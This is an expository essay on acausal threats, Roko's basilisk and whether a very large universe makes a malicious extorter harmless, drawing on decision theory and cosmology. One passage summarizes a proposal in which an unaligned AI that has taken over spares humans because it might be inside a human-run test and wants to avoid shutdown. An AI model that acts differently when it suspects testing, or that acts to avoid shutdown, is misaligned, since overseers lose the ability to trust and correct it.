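# Whether a malicious acausal agent is harmless if it already exists elsewhere in a large universe

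## Acausal threats and very large universes

In an acausal threat, the target works out by reasoning alone that some agent would punish a refusal, whereas an ordinary extorter states the threat to the target. The agent may live in the distant future, in another galaxy, or in a universe that no signal from here can reach. In the best-known thought experiments, it does not exist yet and demands help in coming into existence.

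One cosmological reply to such threats is that if the universe is large and varied enough, every possible agent already exists somewhere in it, including the extorter. On this view, the extorter has nothing left to gain, and the target's refusal changes nothing. Judging the reply requires some decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, because it is far from obvious how two agents could have any bearing on each other without causal contact. It also requires a clear definition of "large enough".

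### Choosing against a predictor

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard puzzle in 1960. A player may take two boxes or only the opaque one. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. Before the player arrived, a predictor with a nearly perfect record forecast the choice, filled the boxes accordingly, and shut them. It put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the player to take that box alone.

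Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best causal consequences. The player can't change what is already in the opaque box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever it contains, so a player who follows the theory should take both.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent should pick the act with the highest expected payoff, given that the agent performs it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take only the opaque box receive $990,000 on average, and players who take both receive $11,000. An agent following the theory therefore takes only the opaque box, and would do the same with any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

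Functional decision theory, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares proposed in 2017, treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure that may run in several places. The predictor could forecast the player's choice only by modelling the procedure the player is now using. The player therefore asks which output would be best everywhere the procedure runs, which again favours taking only the opaque box.

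So functional and evidential decision theory agree here, but for different reasons, and in other cases they disagree. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. On a simple reading, evidential decision theory implies that one should not smoke, because smoking is evidence of having the gene. Functional decision theory, like causal decision theory, gives no reason to abstain, because whether someone has the gene does not depend on a model of anyone's decision.

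The predictor can also be replaced with a copy of the player, as in a prisoner's dilemma between exact duplicates in separate rooms, where whatever one does the other does too. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get $10 each, and if both defect they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing. Causal decision theory still recommends defecting, because the copy's move is causally independent and defecting pays more against either move ($15 rather than $10, or $1 rather than nothing). Copies that both follow this advice get $1 each. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because cooperating is effectively proof that the copy cooperates. Functional decision theory also recommends cooperating, because the same procedure determines both moves, so they cannot differ.

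Decisions that match because similar reasoning produces them are called correlated decisions. The argument does not depend on the distance between the rooms. The recommendations would be the same if the copy were in another galaxy or lived a thousand years later.

Causal decision theory has long been the most popular theory among professional decision theorists. Anyone who accepts it without reservation need not worry about acausal threats, provided the extorter accepts it too. But decision theorists still disagree about it, so an argument against acausal threats is more useful if both sides can accept it.

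### Trading and threatening without contact

Two agents' decisions can correlate even if the agents are not copies of each other. It may be enough that each can predict the other's policy, the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation it might face. If each acts on its prediction in a way that benefits both, they have made an acausal trade.

The LessWrong post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* describes a trade between possible worlds. In some worlds humanity builds AI that shares its aims, and in others an AI with alien aims takes over. Human values have diminishing returns in planets, so one more planet is worth very little to people who already have billions, but an enormous amount to people who have lost everything. The humans who won could therefore devote a few planets to whatever the alien AI values, on the condition that the AI leaves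 one planet to its humans in the worlds where it won. Both sides would gain, although nothing passes between their worlds. The post presents simulations as an easier way to state the proposal. An AI that cannot rule out being inside a human-run test gives up little by sparing one planet, and it has a strong reason to avoid being shut down.

An acausal threat works the same way. Suppose Alice is certain that somebody will build an agent called Bob after her death, and she has read his full program. According to the program, if she leaves Bob a large sum of money, he will do things she would like, and otherwise he will do things she would hate. Alice then seems to have a reason to leave him the money, although he has never communicated with her.

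Much depends on how Bob reasons. If he follows causal decision theory, the threat fails. By the time he could punish Alice, she has already made her decision, so punishing her would use up resources and change nothing. Alice knows this because she has read the program. If he follows something like functional decision theory, he can treat his own policy as what Alice was predicting, and he might therefore carry out the punishment. Whether doing so would ever benefit him depends largely on Alice's own policy towards threats.

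The trade and the threat rely on the same machinery, which tends to obscure a difference in who benefits. The humans and the alien AI both do better than if neither had ever thought of the other. Alice does worse than if Bob had never been possible or she had never thought of him, whether or not she gives in. She therefore has a motive, which parties to a good trade lack, to be the sort of agent that such reasoning doesn't influence.

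### Roko's post

On 23 July 2010 a user called Roko posted a threat of this kind on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality that Yudkowsky had founded the year before, under the title "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours, so most people know it through quotations, many of them in RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a detailed and openly hostile account. The "burden" was the practical problem of how a donor who thought that everything depended on the safe development of AI could give enough to the cause without neglecting the people close to him.

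The agent in the post is benevolent, which surprises people who know only the later versions. Yudkowsky had proposed giving a future superintelligence the goal of carrying out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. An AI with that goal would prevent many deaths, and because more than 150,000 people die every day, it would place a high value on arriving even one day sooner. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about existential risks (dangers that could destroy humanity or its future) and gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. If those people had died by then, the AI would punish simulations of them. The threat of punishment would frighten donors in 2010 into giving more. Roko granted that this was unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust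 thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

Roko's way out relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. A donor who buys a lottery ticket, firmly committed to giving any winnings to AI research, will then win and donate in some branch. Roko proposed that this would count as keeping the donor's side of the bargain, for the price of a ticket. Strictly, the draw has to depend on a quantum event, because with an ordinary drum of numbered balls the same ticket may lose in almost every branch. The organisers could, for instance, assign one radioactive atom to each ticket and pay the holder whose atom decays first. A commenter asked whether Roko was actually doing this, and he answered "sure".

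The original basilisk argument already included the idea that everything happens somewhere, but the idea fit poorly with the rest of the argument. If a donation in one branch is enough to satisfy the AI, it is hard to see why the AI's own existence in one branch would not be enough.

Roko wanted to change the AI's design and did not conclude that anyone should obey it. In the comments he asked for a goal that "can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers" in place of coherent extrapolated volition. Rob Bensinger writes in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) that many later writers confused a conditional with an argument. Roko claimed that *if* people build this kind of AI, it will punish those who held back, and he inferred that they should not build it. RationalWiki and the journalists who relied on it turned this into an attempt to scare people into donating, though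 according to Bensinger none of them cites a case of anyone using the argument that way.

The idea was not entirely Roko's, either. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* traces "acausal blackmail" to a March 2010 post by Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong contributor. The name "basilisk" came later, from a David Langford science-fiction story about an image that harms anyone who looks at it.

### Versions with a selfish or malicious agent

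Retellings soon left out the AI's good intentions. An article in The Conversation about how the thought experiment brought Elon Musk and the musician Grimes together describes an all-powerful AI that might punish people for eternity if they do not help create it, but does not mention the lives it would save. Writers on LessWrong deliberately made a similar change. In their version, the extorter is a superintelligence with almost any goal, and it wants to exist in as many worlds as possible because its goal is served only where it exists.

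This repairs an obvious weakness by replacing the friendly AI with a self-interested extorter, which has no scruples about torturing people. An AI that faithfully carries out what humanity would want seems among the agents least likely to torture anyone, and Yudkowsky has put the probability of a friendly AI doing so at roughly zero.

The repair has a price, though. Roko's benevolent AI has a reason to hurry *here*, since a twin of it in another galaxy does nothing for the 150,000 people who will die on this planet tomorrow. A self-interested extorter that merely wants to exist somewhere has no comparable stake in this planet. If the reply from a large universe works against anything, it works best against that kind of agent. (It works less well if the agent wants to exist *in as many places as possible*, and a good deal will hang on that wording.)

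A malicious agent, one that values suffering for its own sake, has no reason to spare targets who comply unless it also wants something from them. Harm that comes regardless of what the target does is not a threat, because compliance would not avert it.

### How LessWrong received it

Contrary to a common belief, LessWrong's users generally did not accept Roko's argument. Commenters promptly rejected it, mostly on the ground that an AI that already exists would see punishing people for past decisions as a waste of resources. Yudkowsky also rejected it, but he gave the opposite impression by calling Roko an idiot in a furious comment, deleting the post and its discussion, and banning the subject from the site for about five years.

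Outsiders inferred from the ban that the idea was taken seriously. In July 2014 David Auerbach wrote in *Slate* that LessWrong users were "freaked out" by the basilisk. Bensinger objects that Auerbach never established how many users believed in it, if any. He puts much of the blame on the ban, which had kept users from explaining what they thought. In an explanation Bensinger quotes, Yudkowsky says he never thought Roko was right about the benevolent AI, but he feared that someone might develop a variant that worked, and he saw no benefit to anyone in spreading the idea. He has since called his reaction foolish.

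RationalWiki's account is somewhat different. It says some LessWrong users take the argument quite seriously, and some of the original commenters complained that merely reading the post had put them at greater risk. But it concedes that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky advocates the basilisk as true. Despite their different tones, the two accounts can be reconciled: a few people were badly frightened and most were unpersuaded, though neither account gives numbers.

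LessWrong moderators report that threats of this kind have caused some people anxiety. Yudkowsky had already written of "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" in his deletion notice, as RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* reproduces it. Roko later wrote that he wished he had never come across any of these ideas.

### What makes a world "Big"

The term "Big World" comes from Bostrom's (2002) *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, which is not about threats. It means a world so big and random that every possible human observation very probably occurs somewhere. Bostrom uses black holes as an example. They evaporate by emitting particles at random, so a given black hole has a tiny but nonzero chance of emitting any physical object in a given stretch of time, including a boot, a computer, or a human brain in any specified state. With infinitely many black holes, the probability that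 such a brain appears somewhere is one. Any other random process with enough attempts would have the same result.

Bostrom worried about how science could test Big World theories, which imply that every observation occurs somewhere. If such a theory puts the cosmic background radiation at 3.1 kelvin, it still implies that some people measure 2.7, so the fact that somebody measured 2.7 can't count against it. He answered that our evidence is that *we* measured 2.7, and people who get that reading are very rare if the true figure is 3.1. How common something is can therefore matter even if everything exists somewhere.

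From here on, "Big World" means, slightly more broadly, a universe or multiverse in which everything with a non-zero chance of occurring occurs somewhere. Extending the term from observations to agents matters because Bostrom doubts that random processes could produce very large systems such as superclusters of galaxies, and an extorter with vast resources might be a large system.

Four proposals about reality would each deliver a Big World or something bigger:

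- Infinite space: if the universe is flat or open and has the simplest topology, standard Big Bang cosmology makes it spatially infinite, with infinitely many planets.
- Quantum branches: on the many-worlds interpretation, which began with the physicist Hugh Everett, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch.
- Mathematical structures: the cosmologist Max Tegmark holds that every mathematical structure exists physically, and that our universe is one of them.
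- Possible worlds: the philosopher David Lewis held that every way a world could be is a way some world really is, and that those worlds are as concrete as this one.

All four proposals are claims of plenitude, meaning that every possible thing of some kind exists, but they differ in the kind. Infinite space and quantum branches contain at most what the known laws of physics allow, while Tegmark's and Lewis's proposals add worlds with quite different laws. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* conflates Everett's branches with Lewis's worlds, as many people do. The difference matters here because an extorter that physics forbids could exist in some of Lewis's worlds but in none of Everett's branches. The four proposals also differ greatly in how much evidence supports them.

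People have combined acausal trade with plenitude since at least 2018. Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed*, a half-joking speculation about God from that year, names acausal trade and the "Tegmarkian multiverse" among the five ideas needed to follow it. The two fit together because agents in separate worlds can't exchange signals and so can only deal with each other acausally, and a full enough multiverse contains a counterpart for any deal that anyone could describe. It also contains an extorter for any threat, and that extorter exists whether or not a target on Earth does anything to help it.

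## The argument that a threat loses its force if the agent already exists

People can argue in three ways that an extorter's threat is empty if the extorter exists whatever anyone on Earth does. The extorter may have nothing left to demand, the target may have nothing left to change, or there may be so many extorters, with such different demands, that no single one deserves obedience. These arguments are easy to confuse. All three can start from a Big World, but each needs a further premise, and those premises have almost nothing in common. In the lists below, the premise most open to doubt is in italics.

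### Nothing left to demand

1. *The extorter makes threats only so that it will exist somewhere.*
2. In a Big World it exists somewhere, whatever any target does.
3. An agent doesn't go to the expense of threatening people for something it already has.
4. Therefore the extorter threatens nobody.

The first premise describes a very unusual agent, because most agents want to exist as a means to something else. An AI that wants to make paperclips (the stock example of an arbitrary goal) wants to exist so that there will be more paperclips, and it wouldn't stop if it learned that a twin was already making some in another galaxy. In *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a LessWrong post by someone who fears that such threats can succeed, the extorter accordingly wants to increase "the number and proportion of possible worlds" that contain it.

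Number and proportion come apart in an infinite universe. If infinitely many copies of the extorter already exist, one more leaves the number where it was, so the argument succeeds against an agent that merely counts its copies. The proportion could still rise, say from one planet in a million to one in a thousand, and an agent that cares about the proportion has plenty left to demand. (What a proportion of an infinite whole could mean is a question about measure, and a hard one.)

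An extorter may also want something other than existence. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* reproduces an example from Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong commenter, about an AI called Egbert in another universe. Egbert will torture puppies unless a New Yorker named Tom Carmody buys the complete works of the science-fiction writer Robert Sheckley. Egbert already exists. He wants Carmody to buy the books, and the existence of more Egberts elsewhere would not make that happen.

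A defender of the argument could answer that Egbert already has what he wants, because in a Big World some copy of Tom buys the books anyway. This works only if Egbert is content with a sale *somewhere*. But an agent that wanted things only to happen somewhere, and knew that it lived in a Big World, would have no reason to do anything, including threatening Tom. The argument therefore rules out threats only from the extorters that were least likely to make them.

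### Nothing left to change

1. In a Big World, everything with a non-zero chance of occurring occurs somewhere.
2. Some copy of the target therefore suffers the punishment, and another escapes it, whatever the target does here.
3. *A target has no reason to act for the sake of an outcome that happens somewhere in any case.*
4. Therefore the threat gives the target no reason to comply.

This argument does not depend on the extorter's motives, so it applies to Egbert as readily as to an AI that wants to exist. The problem is that it applies to everything else too. Some copy of a driver crashes somewhere whether or not this driver brakes, but few people would conclude that brakes are pointless. The third premise also does not favour refusal over compliance. If the target has no reason to pay because paying changes nothing, he also has no reason to keep his money, since some copy of him keeps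 it in any case.

The obvious repair is to judge outcomes by how many copies suffer, or what share of them. Bostrom's answer to his puzzle about evidence similarly relied on shares. But if shares matter, compliance might change them, so the argument no longer works as it stands. The question of whether any version of the third premise holds applies to choices in general, not only to threats.

In the LessWrong thread *Is acausal extortion possible*, someone asks for an argument against acausal extortion that would work even if all possible worlds are real. A commenter replies that every logically possible good and bad thing would then be real somewhere, including agents attempting extortion and others giving in to extorters they have only imagined, whether or not any of them is justified. The commenter then asks what is left to find out and suggests two possibilities: when anyone is justified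 in believing in acausal interactions, and what "the many gods of the multiverse" demand, taken together. The commenter does not argue that nothing the target does matters, though the reply could easily have led there.

### No single demand

1. For each extorter that punishes refusal, a Big World contains another that punishes compliance just as harshly.
2. *The target has no reason to give either of them more weight than the other.*
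3. Threats of equal weight that pull in opposite directions cancel.
4. Therefore none of them gives the target a reason to obey.

If Egbert tortures puppies unless Tom buys the books, some anti-Egbert tortures them if he does. The argument adapts the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that it is prudent to live as a believer even if you are unsure that God exists, because of the prospect of heaven or hell. Critics reply that a different god might punish such calculated piety. RationalWiki's machine counterpart to that god is AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which blames humanity for its tortured existence. People who helped to build such an AI out of fear would be the first targets of its revenge.

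This argument doesn't need a Big World. Someone who thinks that none of these agents exists can still weigh one possible agent against another. Assuming that they all exist doesn't support the second premise either, because we can know that two kinds of agent exist without knowing which is more common. If a thousand AIs want to exist for every one that resents existing, their demands don't balance.

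*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* credits a LessWrong user called interstice with a more specific version. In it, so many possible AIs might compete for acausal influence over the people who could create them that nobody could make an informed decision to obey any one of them, especially since each would have an incentive to punish those who helped a rival. The post replies that agents clever enough to compete acausally could also cooperate acausally, and would gain more by it. This is speculative, since agents with very different goals would have to settle on the same threat. But it is one way the demands might fail to balance, and the second premise needs a reason to think they do balance.

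An argument from ignorance often accompanies the argument from cancellation. A commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, another LessWrong post, remarks that it is easy to imagine any number of goals that someone might later suffer for neglecting, and that there is no particular way to know which god to bet on. This is easier to believe than cancellation because it doesn't require the threats to balance, only that nobody can tell which ones outweigh the others. However, it provides no answer for a target who thinks he can tell.

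### How the arguments come apart

Each of the three arguments can fail without the others failing. The first, that an extorter who wants only to exist somewhere has nothing left to demand, fails for Egbert because he wants a sale, but the other two don't depend on what he wants. The argument that nothing is left to change fails if the share of copies that suffer matters. The argument that opposite threats cancel fails in a universe where one demand is a thousand times more common than its opposite.

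Combining these arguments doesn't make the case stronger. Someone who believes that nothing is left to change has no use for cancellation, because on that view there are no threats with any weight to cancel. Adding the claim that the extorter has nothing left to demand is even worse, because it implies that the extorter threatens nobody, while the belief that nothing is left to change depends on some copy of the target being punished.

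### Where the arguments come from

None of the three has a canonical paper. They appear in forum threads and wiki articles, mostly in a sentence or two, and nobody seems to have defended them at length as replies to acausal threats.

The argument from opposite demands has the clearest origin. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky remarked in the original discussion of July 2010 that one could postulate an opposing AI just as reasonably as Roko had postulated his. This seems to be the earliest clear statement of the argument by a named person, although Yudkowsky was discussing hypothetical AIs and did not claim that they all exist. In 2020 Roko himself likened the basilisk to Pascal's wager and argued that the many-gods objection refutes both.

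The argument that the extorter has nothing left to demand closely resembles an objection by Roko's first commenters that punishment would waste resources. An older wording of the LessWrong wiki's article *Roko's basilisk* comes closest to the argument. It gave the reason that once the agent exists, it can no longer affect the probability of its existence, but editors later dropped that reason. On Reddit in 2014, Yudkowsky wrote that the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk is that the agent gains nothing by punishing, but he added that most challenges to causal decision theory's advice in the prisoner's dilemma also challenge this objection.

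Whatever its other faults, the Big World version doesn't depend on causal decision theory. An extorter that wanted only to exist somewhere would gain nothing from acausal influence either. But this version has no identifiable author, and neither does the argument that the target has nothing left to change, at least as a reply to threats. The comment about modal realism in *Is acausal extortion possible* comes close to the second argument, and so, in its way, does Roko's lottery scheme, in which a donation in one branch was supposed to be enough.

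The closest argument in an academic journal is about acausal trade. Heinen (2022) argues against such trade in Tegmark's multiverse, partly because AIs in different universes would have to simulate one another's worlds. A perfect simulation would presumably be qualitatively identical to the real world, and it is then hard to say what makes it a simulation, so each AI would apparently have to generate real universes inside its own. If this objection succeeds, it should also count against threats between universes, but only because the parties couldn't model each other, regardless of whether the extorter already exists.

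### Three senses of "harmless"

Someone who calls the extorter harmless may mean that it hurts nobody, that it hurts nobody the target has reason to care about, or that its existence gives the target no reason to act differently. A tyrant in a galaxy that no influence from here can reach still hurts his subjects, and a decent person has reason to care about them. But if nothing anyone here does makes any difference to him, he gives nobody here a reason to act differently.

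| Argument | Hurts nobody | Hurts nobody the target has reason to care about | Gives no reason to act differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing left to demand | Only if the extorter merely wants to exist somewhere, and reasons well | Only on the same condition | Only on the same condition |
| Nothing left to change | No | No | Yes, if outcomes that happen anyway give no reasons |
| No single demand | No | No | Yes, if the threats balance |

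The condition in the first row is stricter than it looks. If the universe contains every possible agent, the extorter exists, but so do extorters that punish people pointlessly, out of spite, by mistake, or for no reason. Opposite demands make this worse, because they add agents that punish compliance to the ones that punish refusal.

The three arguments can show that the target needn't care about the victims only by showing that there are none. Showing that the target needn't care about victims who do exist takes a premise about ethics or personal identity. RationalWiki's article contains one: people who don't regard a simulated copy as themselves won't feel its torture as their own, so torturing the copy gives the extorter no leverage over them. But most people have some reason to care about the pain of others, including copies, and the premise wouldn't help Tom, since Egbert is threatening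 puppies.

Together, then, the arguments could establish mainly the claim about reasons for action. This claim is weaker than "the extorter hurts nobody", but if it is true, the threat is no reason for the target to obey.

### The opposite inference

The same cosmology can also support a worry, because it undermines the natural defence that the threatening agent is imaginary or very unlikely to exist. RationalWiki lists a non-negligible chance of this very particular AI ever existing as one of the basilisk's requirements. In a Big World, however, an extorter with any chance of existing certainly exists somewhere. Bob's apparent hold over Alice depends on this kind of certainty in the LessWrong wiki's account.

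However, Alice knows much more about Bob than that he exists. She knows that his behaviour depends on whether she in particular leaves him the money. A Big World contains agents that care what a given target does, but it also contains agents that ignore the target and agents that want the opposite. We can't infer how common each kind is from the fact that it exists.

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* drops the deal altogether and supposes that the world is full of simulated people whom somebody made to think about the basilisk. Perhaps one person in 10,000 thinks about it in an ordinary world, while nearly everybody does in the simulated one, so thinking about it would be strong evidence for the simulations. But the post concedes that the same reasoning favours any hypothesis on which most observers have exactly these thoughts, and that it may lead to solipsism. The reasoning would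 equally favour a world whose simulators reward refusal, so it gives no reason to single out the one with the punishments. In the comments, the author also doubts the probability step.

Advocates of acausal cooperation also rely on a large universe. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls evidence that such cooperation can't be trusted with few participants, and concludes that the size of the universe was critical to convincing each participant that cooperating is worthwhile. If that is right, a large universe makes acausal dealings in general more plausible, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the universe's size as a reply to acausal threats.

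Still, the existence of extorters somewhere in the universe doesn't make one more likely to arise on a particular planet. Suppose each planet has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing an extorter. If there were only one planet, there would almost certainly be no extorter, whereas among infinitely many planets, extorters would certainly exist, on about one in a trillion. Any given planet's chance of producing one is the same in both cases.

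## Whether a large universe contains every possible agent

Infinite space alone doesn't guarantee that every possible agent exists, though people often assume it does. The decimal 0.1010010001... has infinitely many digits and never settles into a repeating pattern, yet it contains no 2. An infinite universe could similarly lack some possible agents, so the claim that the extorter must exist somewhere needs further premises about what fills the space.

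### From infinite space to duplicates

The cosmologists Garriga and Vilenkin, in *Many worlds in one*, supplied such premises in 2001. They consider regions as large as the part of the universe we can observe, and follow each one from the time when the early universe became transparent to light until now. Spelled out, their argument is:

1. Only finitely many distinguishable histories can unfold in such a region.
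2. The universe contains infinitely many of these regions.
3. Every history that respects the exact conservation laws (of energy and electric charge, for example) has a non-zero chance of occurring in each region, and distant regions develop independently.
4. Therefore every such history occurs in infinitely many regions.

In classical physics the first premise would be false, because two histories could differ by an arbitrarily small shift in one particle. Quantum mechanics limits how finely histories can be distinguished. Histories that are too similar interfere with each other, so they can't be counted as separate alternatives, as Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin explain in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*. Garriga and Vilenkin therefore divide a region's spacetime into cells and sort the possible values of each physical quantity into bins. A history assigns one bin to each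 cell, so a single quantity with B bins and C cells has B^C histories. C is about 10^244 with the smallest cells that physics might allow, and below 10^150 with atom-sized cells, which Garriga and Vilenkin consider more realistic. In both cases the number of histories is finite, though extremely large.

The first two premises guarantee only that some history repeats infinitely often, and that history could be lifeless. The conclusion that every possible agent exists depends mostly on the third premise. If an event has probability p in each of n independent regions, the probability that it happens in none of them is (1 − p)^n. For a one-in-a-billion event, that probability is about 37% with a billion regions, less than one in a trillion with 30 billion, and zero with infinitely many.

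This calculation doesn't use the first premise, which matters only for exact duplicates. Many different arrangements of matter would count as a hostile AI, so it is easier to establish that one exists somewhere than that an exact duplicate of Earth does.

The best-known estimates, however, are for duplicates. In *Parallel Universes*, Tegmark (2003) estimated that the nearest exact copy of a given person is about 10^(10^29) metres away. The exponent alone is a 1 followed by 29 zeros. By comparison, the edge of the observable universe is about 4 × 10^26 metres away. He put the nearest copy of everything within 100 light-years of us at 10^(10^91) metres, and the nearest copy of the whole observable universe at 10^(10^115) metres.

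The last figure comes from counting the ways protons could be arranged in a region of that size. If the region is no hotter than 100 million degrees, it has room for about 10^115 protons. Each slot is either full or empty, which gives 2^(10^115) arrangements, and a search would have to cover roughly that many regions to find a match. Tegmark called the estimate for a person crude and thought the nearest copy was probably much closer, because the planet formation and evolution that produced the original occur everywhere.

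### Where the argument could fail

Garriga and Vilenkin derive their infinity of regions from inflation, the theory that space expanded enormously in its first moments. In most models, inflation stops in some places but always continues in others. Each place where it has stopped is infinite as measured from inside, although Knobe and colleagues point out that the universe as a whole may be finite at any given moment of "global" time. Models predict endless inflation, but nobody has observed it. The physicist Paul Steinhardt, who helped develop the theory of inflation, now criticizes it.

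Infinite space could also lack variety. If the observable region repeated exactly in every direction, there would be infinitely many regions but only one history, because the regions would not be independent. If an infinite space contained only a finite amount of matter, nearly all of the space would be empty.

Tegmark responds to the wallpaper universe by arguing that inflation's quantum fluctuations set the initial conditions at random and gave every possible arrangement some chance. If so, sampling different places in one universe gives the same distribution as repeating the random process many times at one place. He responds to the mostly empty universe by pointing out that matter becomes more even at larger scales. The mass inside a sphere varies by about 1% at a radius of 10^25 metres, and by about 0.001% near the edge of what we can observe. This is good evidence that the galaxies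 don't stop just beyond the horizon, and concluding that they never stop is a natural extrapolation, though still an extrapolation.

An event that is possible but has probability zero need not happen anywhere, however many regions the universe contains. For example, a fair coin tossed forever could land heads every time, although the probability of that is zero. Knobe and colleagues grant that an infinite universe might similarly contain only finitely many regions with a given history, but they set this case aside because its probability is zero.

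This matters because the punishment in popular retellings is eternal. Garriga and Vilenkin argue that a civilisation has some chance of surviving for any finite time, however long, because random fluctuations could keep supplying it with energy after the stars have died. But the chance falls sharply as the time gets longer. If it falls towards zero, the chance of surviving forever is zero, and the universe may contain extorters that punish people for a trillion years but none that punish them for eternity.

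*About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space* (Soler Gil and Alfonseca, 2013) gives the most detailed criticism of the argument. It first criticizes a version that George Ellis and G. B. Brundrit published in 1979, which relies on classical physics. In a classical universe there are more possible histories than planets, even if both are infinite, so every planet could have a history of its own. This is a fair objection to the claim that histories repeat exactly, but it does not count against the hostile AI existing elsewhere.

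Soler Gil and Alfonseca also argue that even a nearly identical history has probability zero, because the histories close to a given one fill a finite volume in an infinite space of possibilities. That would follow only if every part of the infinite space were equally likely, and no probability distribution has that property. But they are right that life's existence here doesn't prove that life had a non-zero chance of arising.

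Soler Gil and Alfonseca object to Garriga and Vilenkin's argument on the grounds that gravity allows unlimited densities, as in the big bang, and that an expanding universe may keep making room for new histories. Neither point seems decisive. Garriga and Vilenkin put all extreme densities in a single bin and consider a fixed span of time starting well after the big bang, in which expansion can add only a limited number of cells. It is harder to dismiss Soler Gil and Alfonseca's broader complaint that the argument needs several conjectures to be true together, including infinite space and a disputed interpretation of quantum mechanics. Garriga and Vilenkin themselves call their argument "far from being a rigorous proof".

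### What recent measurements say about infinite space

Cosmologists measure the curvature of space with a parameter written Ω_K. It is zero if space is flat, positive if space is "open" (curved like a saddle), and negative if space is "closed" (curved like a sphere, and therefore finite).

The latest results slightly favour open space. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) combined a large survey of galaxies and quasars with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, and found Ω_K = 0.0021 ± 0.0011, just under two standard deviations from flat. A similar combination in *SPT-3G D1* (2025), which analyses South Pole Telescope data, gave a result 2.5 standard deviations from flat.

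The evidence for this lean towards open space is weak. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) reports a deviation from flatness of about 2.4 standard deviations, which falls below 2 with a different analysis of the microwave background. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) notes that the Planck satellite's 2018 data alone pointed towards closed space. Inflation should also have left space so flat that current instruments could not detect any curvature. If the lean towards open space is real, it favours infinite space but fits poorly with inflation, which Garriga and Vilenkin rely on to argue that space is infinite.

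Even a perfect measurement of zero curvature wouldn't show that space is infinite. *The Topology of the Universe* (Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2026) calls the belief that flat space must be infinite a "long-standing misconception". Flat space can be finite if it connects back to itself, like the screen of an old video game where a spaceship that leaves on the right reappears on the left. There are 18 ways to connect flat space, including the ordinary infinite one, and infinitely many ways to connect each kind of curved space. Finite spaces also appear in quantum accounts of how the universe began, which gives some physicists theoretical reasons to take them seriously, according to *Limited Impact of CMB B-mode Polarization on Constraints on Cosmic Topology* (2026).

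Searches for a finite shape for space have found no definite sign of one, but Copi and colleagues stress that the searches exclude only some shapes, sizes and positions of the observer. Tegmark was less cautious. In 2003 he listed the microwave background as evidence for "flat, infinite space", and *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) still describes the resulting multitude of regions as "rather uncontroversial".

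If space is finite, the universe can be very large and still be too small for the argument for duplicates to work. A universe a million times as wide as the part we can observe would be about 10^33 metres across, far short of 10^(10^29) metres. Light in a finite space can also reach an observer by several routes, so the same galaxy may appear in several parts of the sky, but these repeated images don't increase the number of extorters.

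Infinite space with varied contents is therefore a reasonable working assumption, and the simplest one that fits the data. But cosmologists don't know enough for anyone to tell a frightened person that the extorter certainly exists elsewhere.

### Branches, mathematical structures and possible worlds

Tegmark sorts multiverses into four levels. Level I consists of the distant regions of ordinary space. Level II adds other bubbles where inflation has ended, in which the constants of nature, the kinds of particle and the number of dimensions may differ. Level III consists of the quantum branches of the many-worlds interpretation, and Level IV contains every mathematical structure.

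Tegmark argues that the branches of Level III add no new kinds of universe. The same quantum fluctuations that made distant regions differ also made branches differ, so the range of histories across the branches matches the range across space. An extorter that can't exist anywhere in Levels I and II can't exist in a branch either. But someone who doubts that space is infinite can still expect the same range of agents if they accept many worlds, which mainly requires that quantum mechanics holds without exception. Experiments have found no exception so far, but physicists still disagree about whether the other branches are real.

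Level IV assumes that the physical world *is* a mathematical structure and that all mathematical structures exist in the same sense. Tegmark supports the first assumption by citing the success of mathematics in physics. For the second, he asks why one set of equations should describe a real universe while others do not, and proposes that all of them do. This would remove the question, but the question may also have no answer, and the usefulness of mathematics in describing this universe is no evidence that other equations describe real universes.

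If Level IV exists, it contains every computer program. Running a program means repeatedly applying a fixed rule to a whole number that represents the state of the memory, and such a rule is a mathematical structure. Any extorter that a program can fully specify would therefore exist, whether or not anyone built a machine to run it.

Lewis had a quite different argument for his plurality of worlds. According to Bricker's *David Lewis*, he argued that possible worlds make philosophy simpler and more unified, for instance by explaining "necessarily" as "in every world", and that their usefulness is a reason to believe in them. Lewis did not consider the argument decisive. It also assumes that a more useful theory is more likely to be true, which many people would dispute when the theory requires infinitely many universes.

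Lewis also had trouble stating that *all* the possibilities are there. His first attempt was that every way a world could be is a way that some world is. But he identifies ways a world could be with worlds, so this means only that every world is some world. He conceded, in a passage quoted in *Plenitude and Recombination* (Wilson 2021), that it would be true even if there were only seventeen worlds, or none. Likewise, if "possible" just means "existing in some world", then "every possible agent exists" is true by definition and doesn't establish whether any particular extorter exists.

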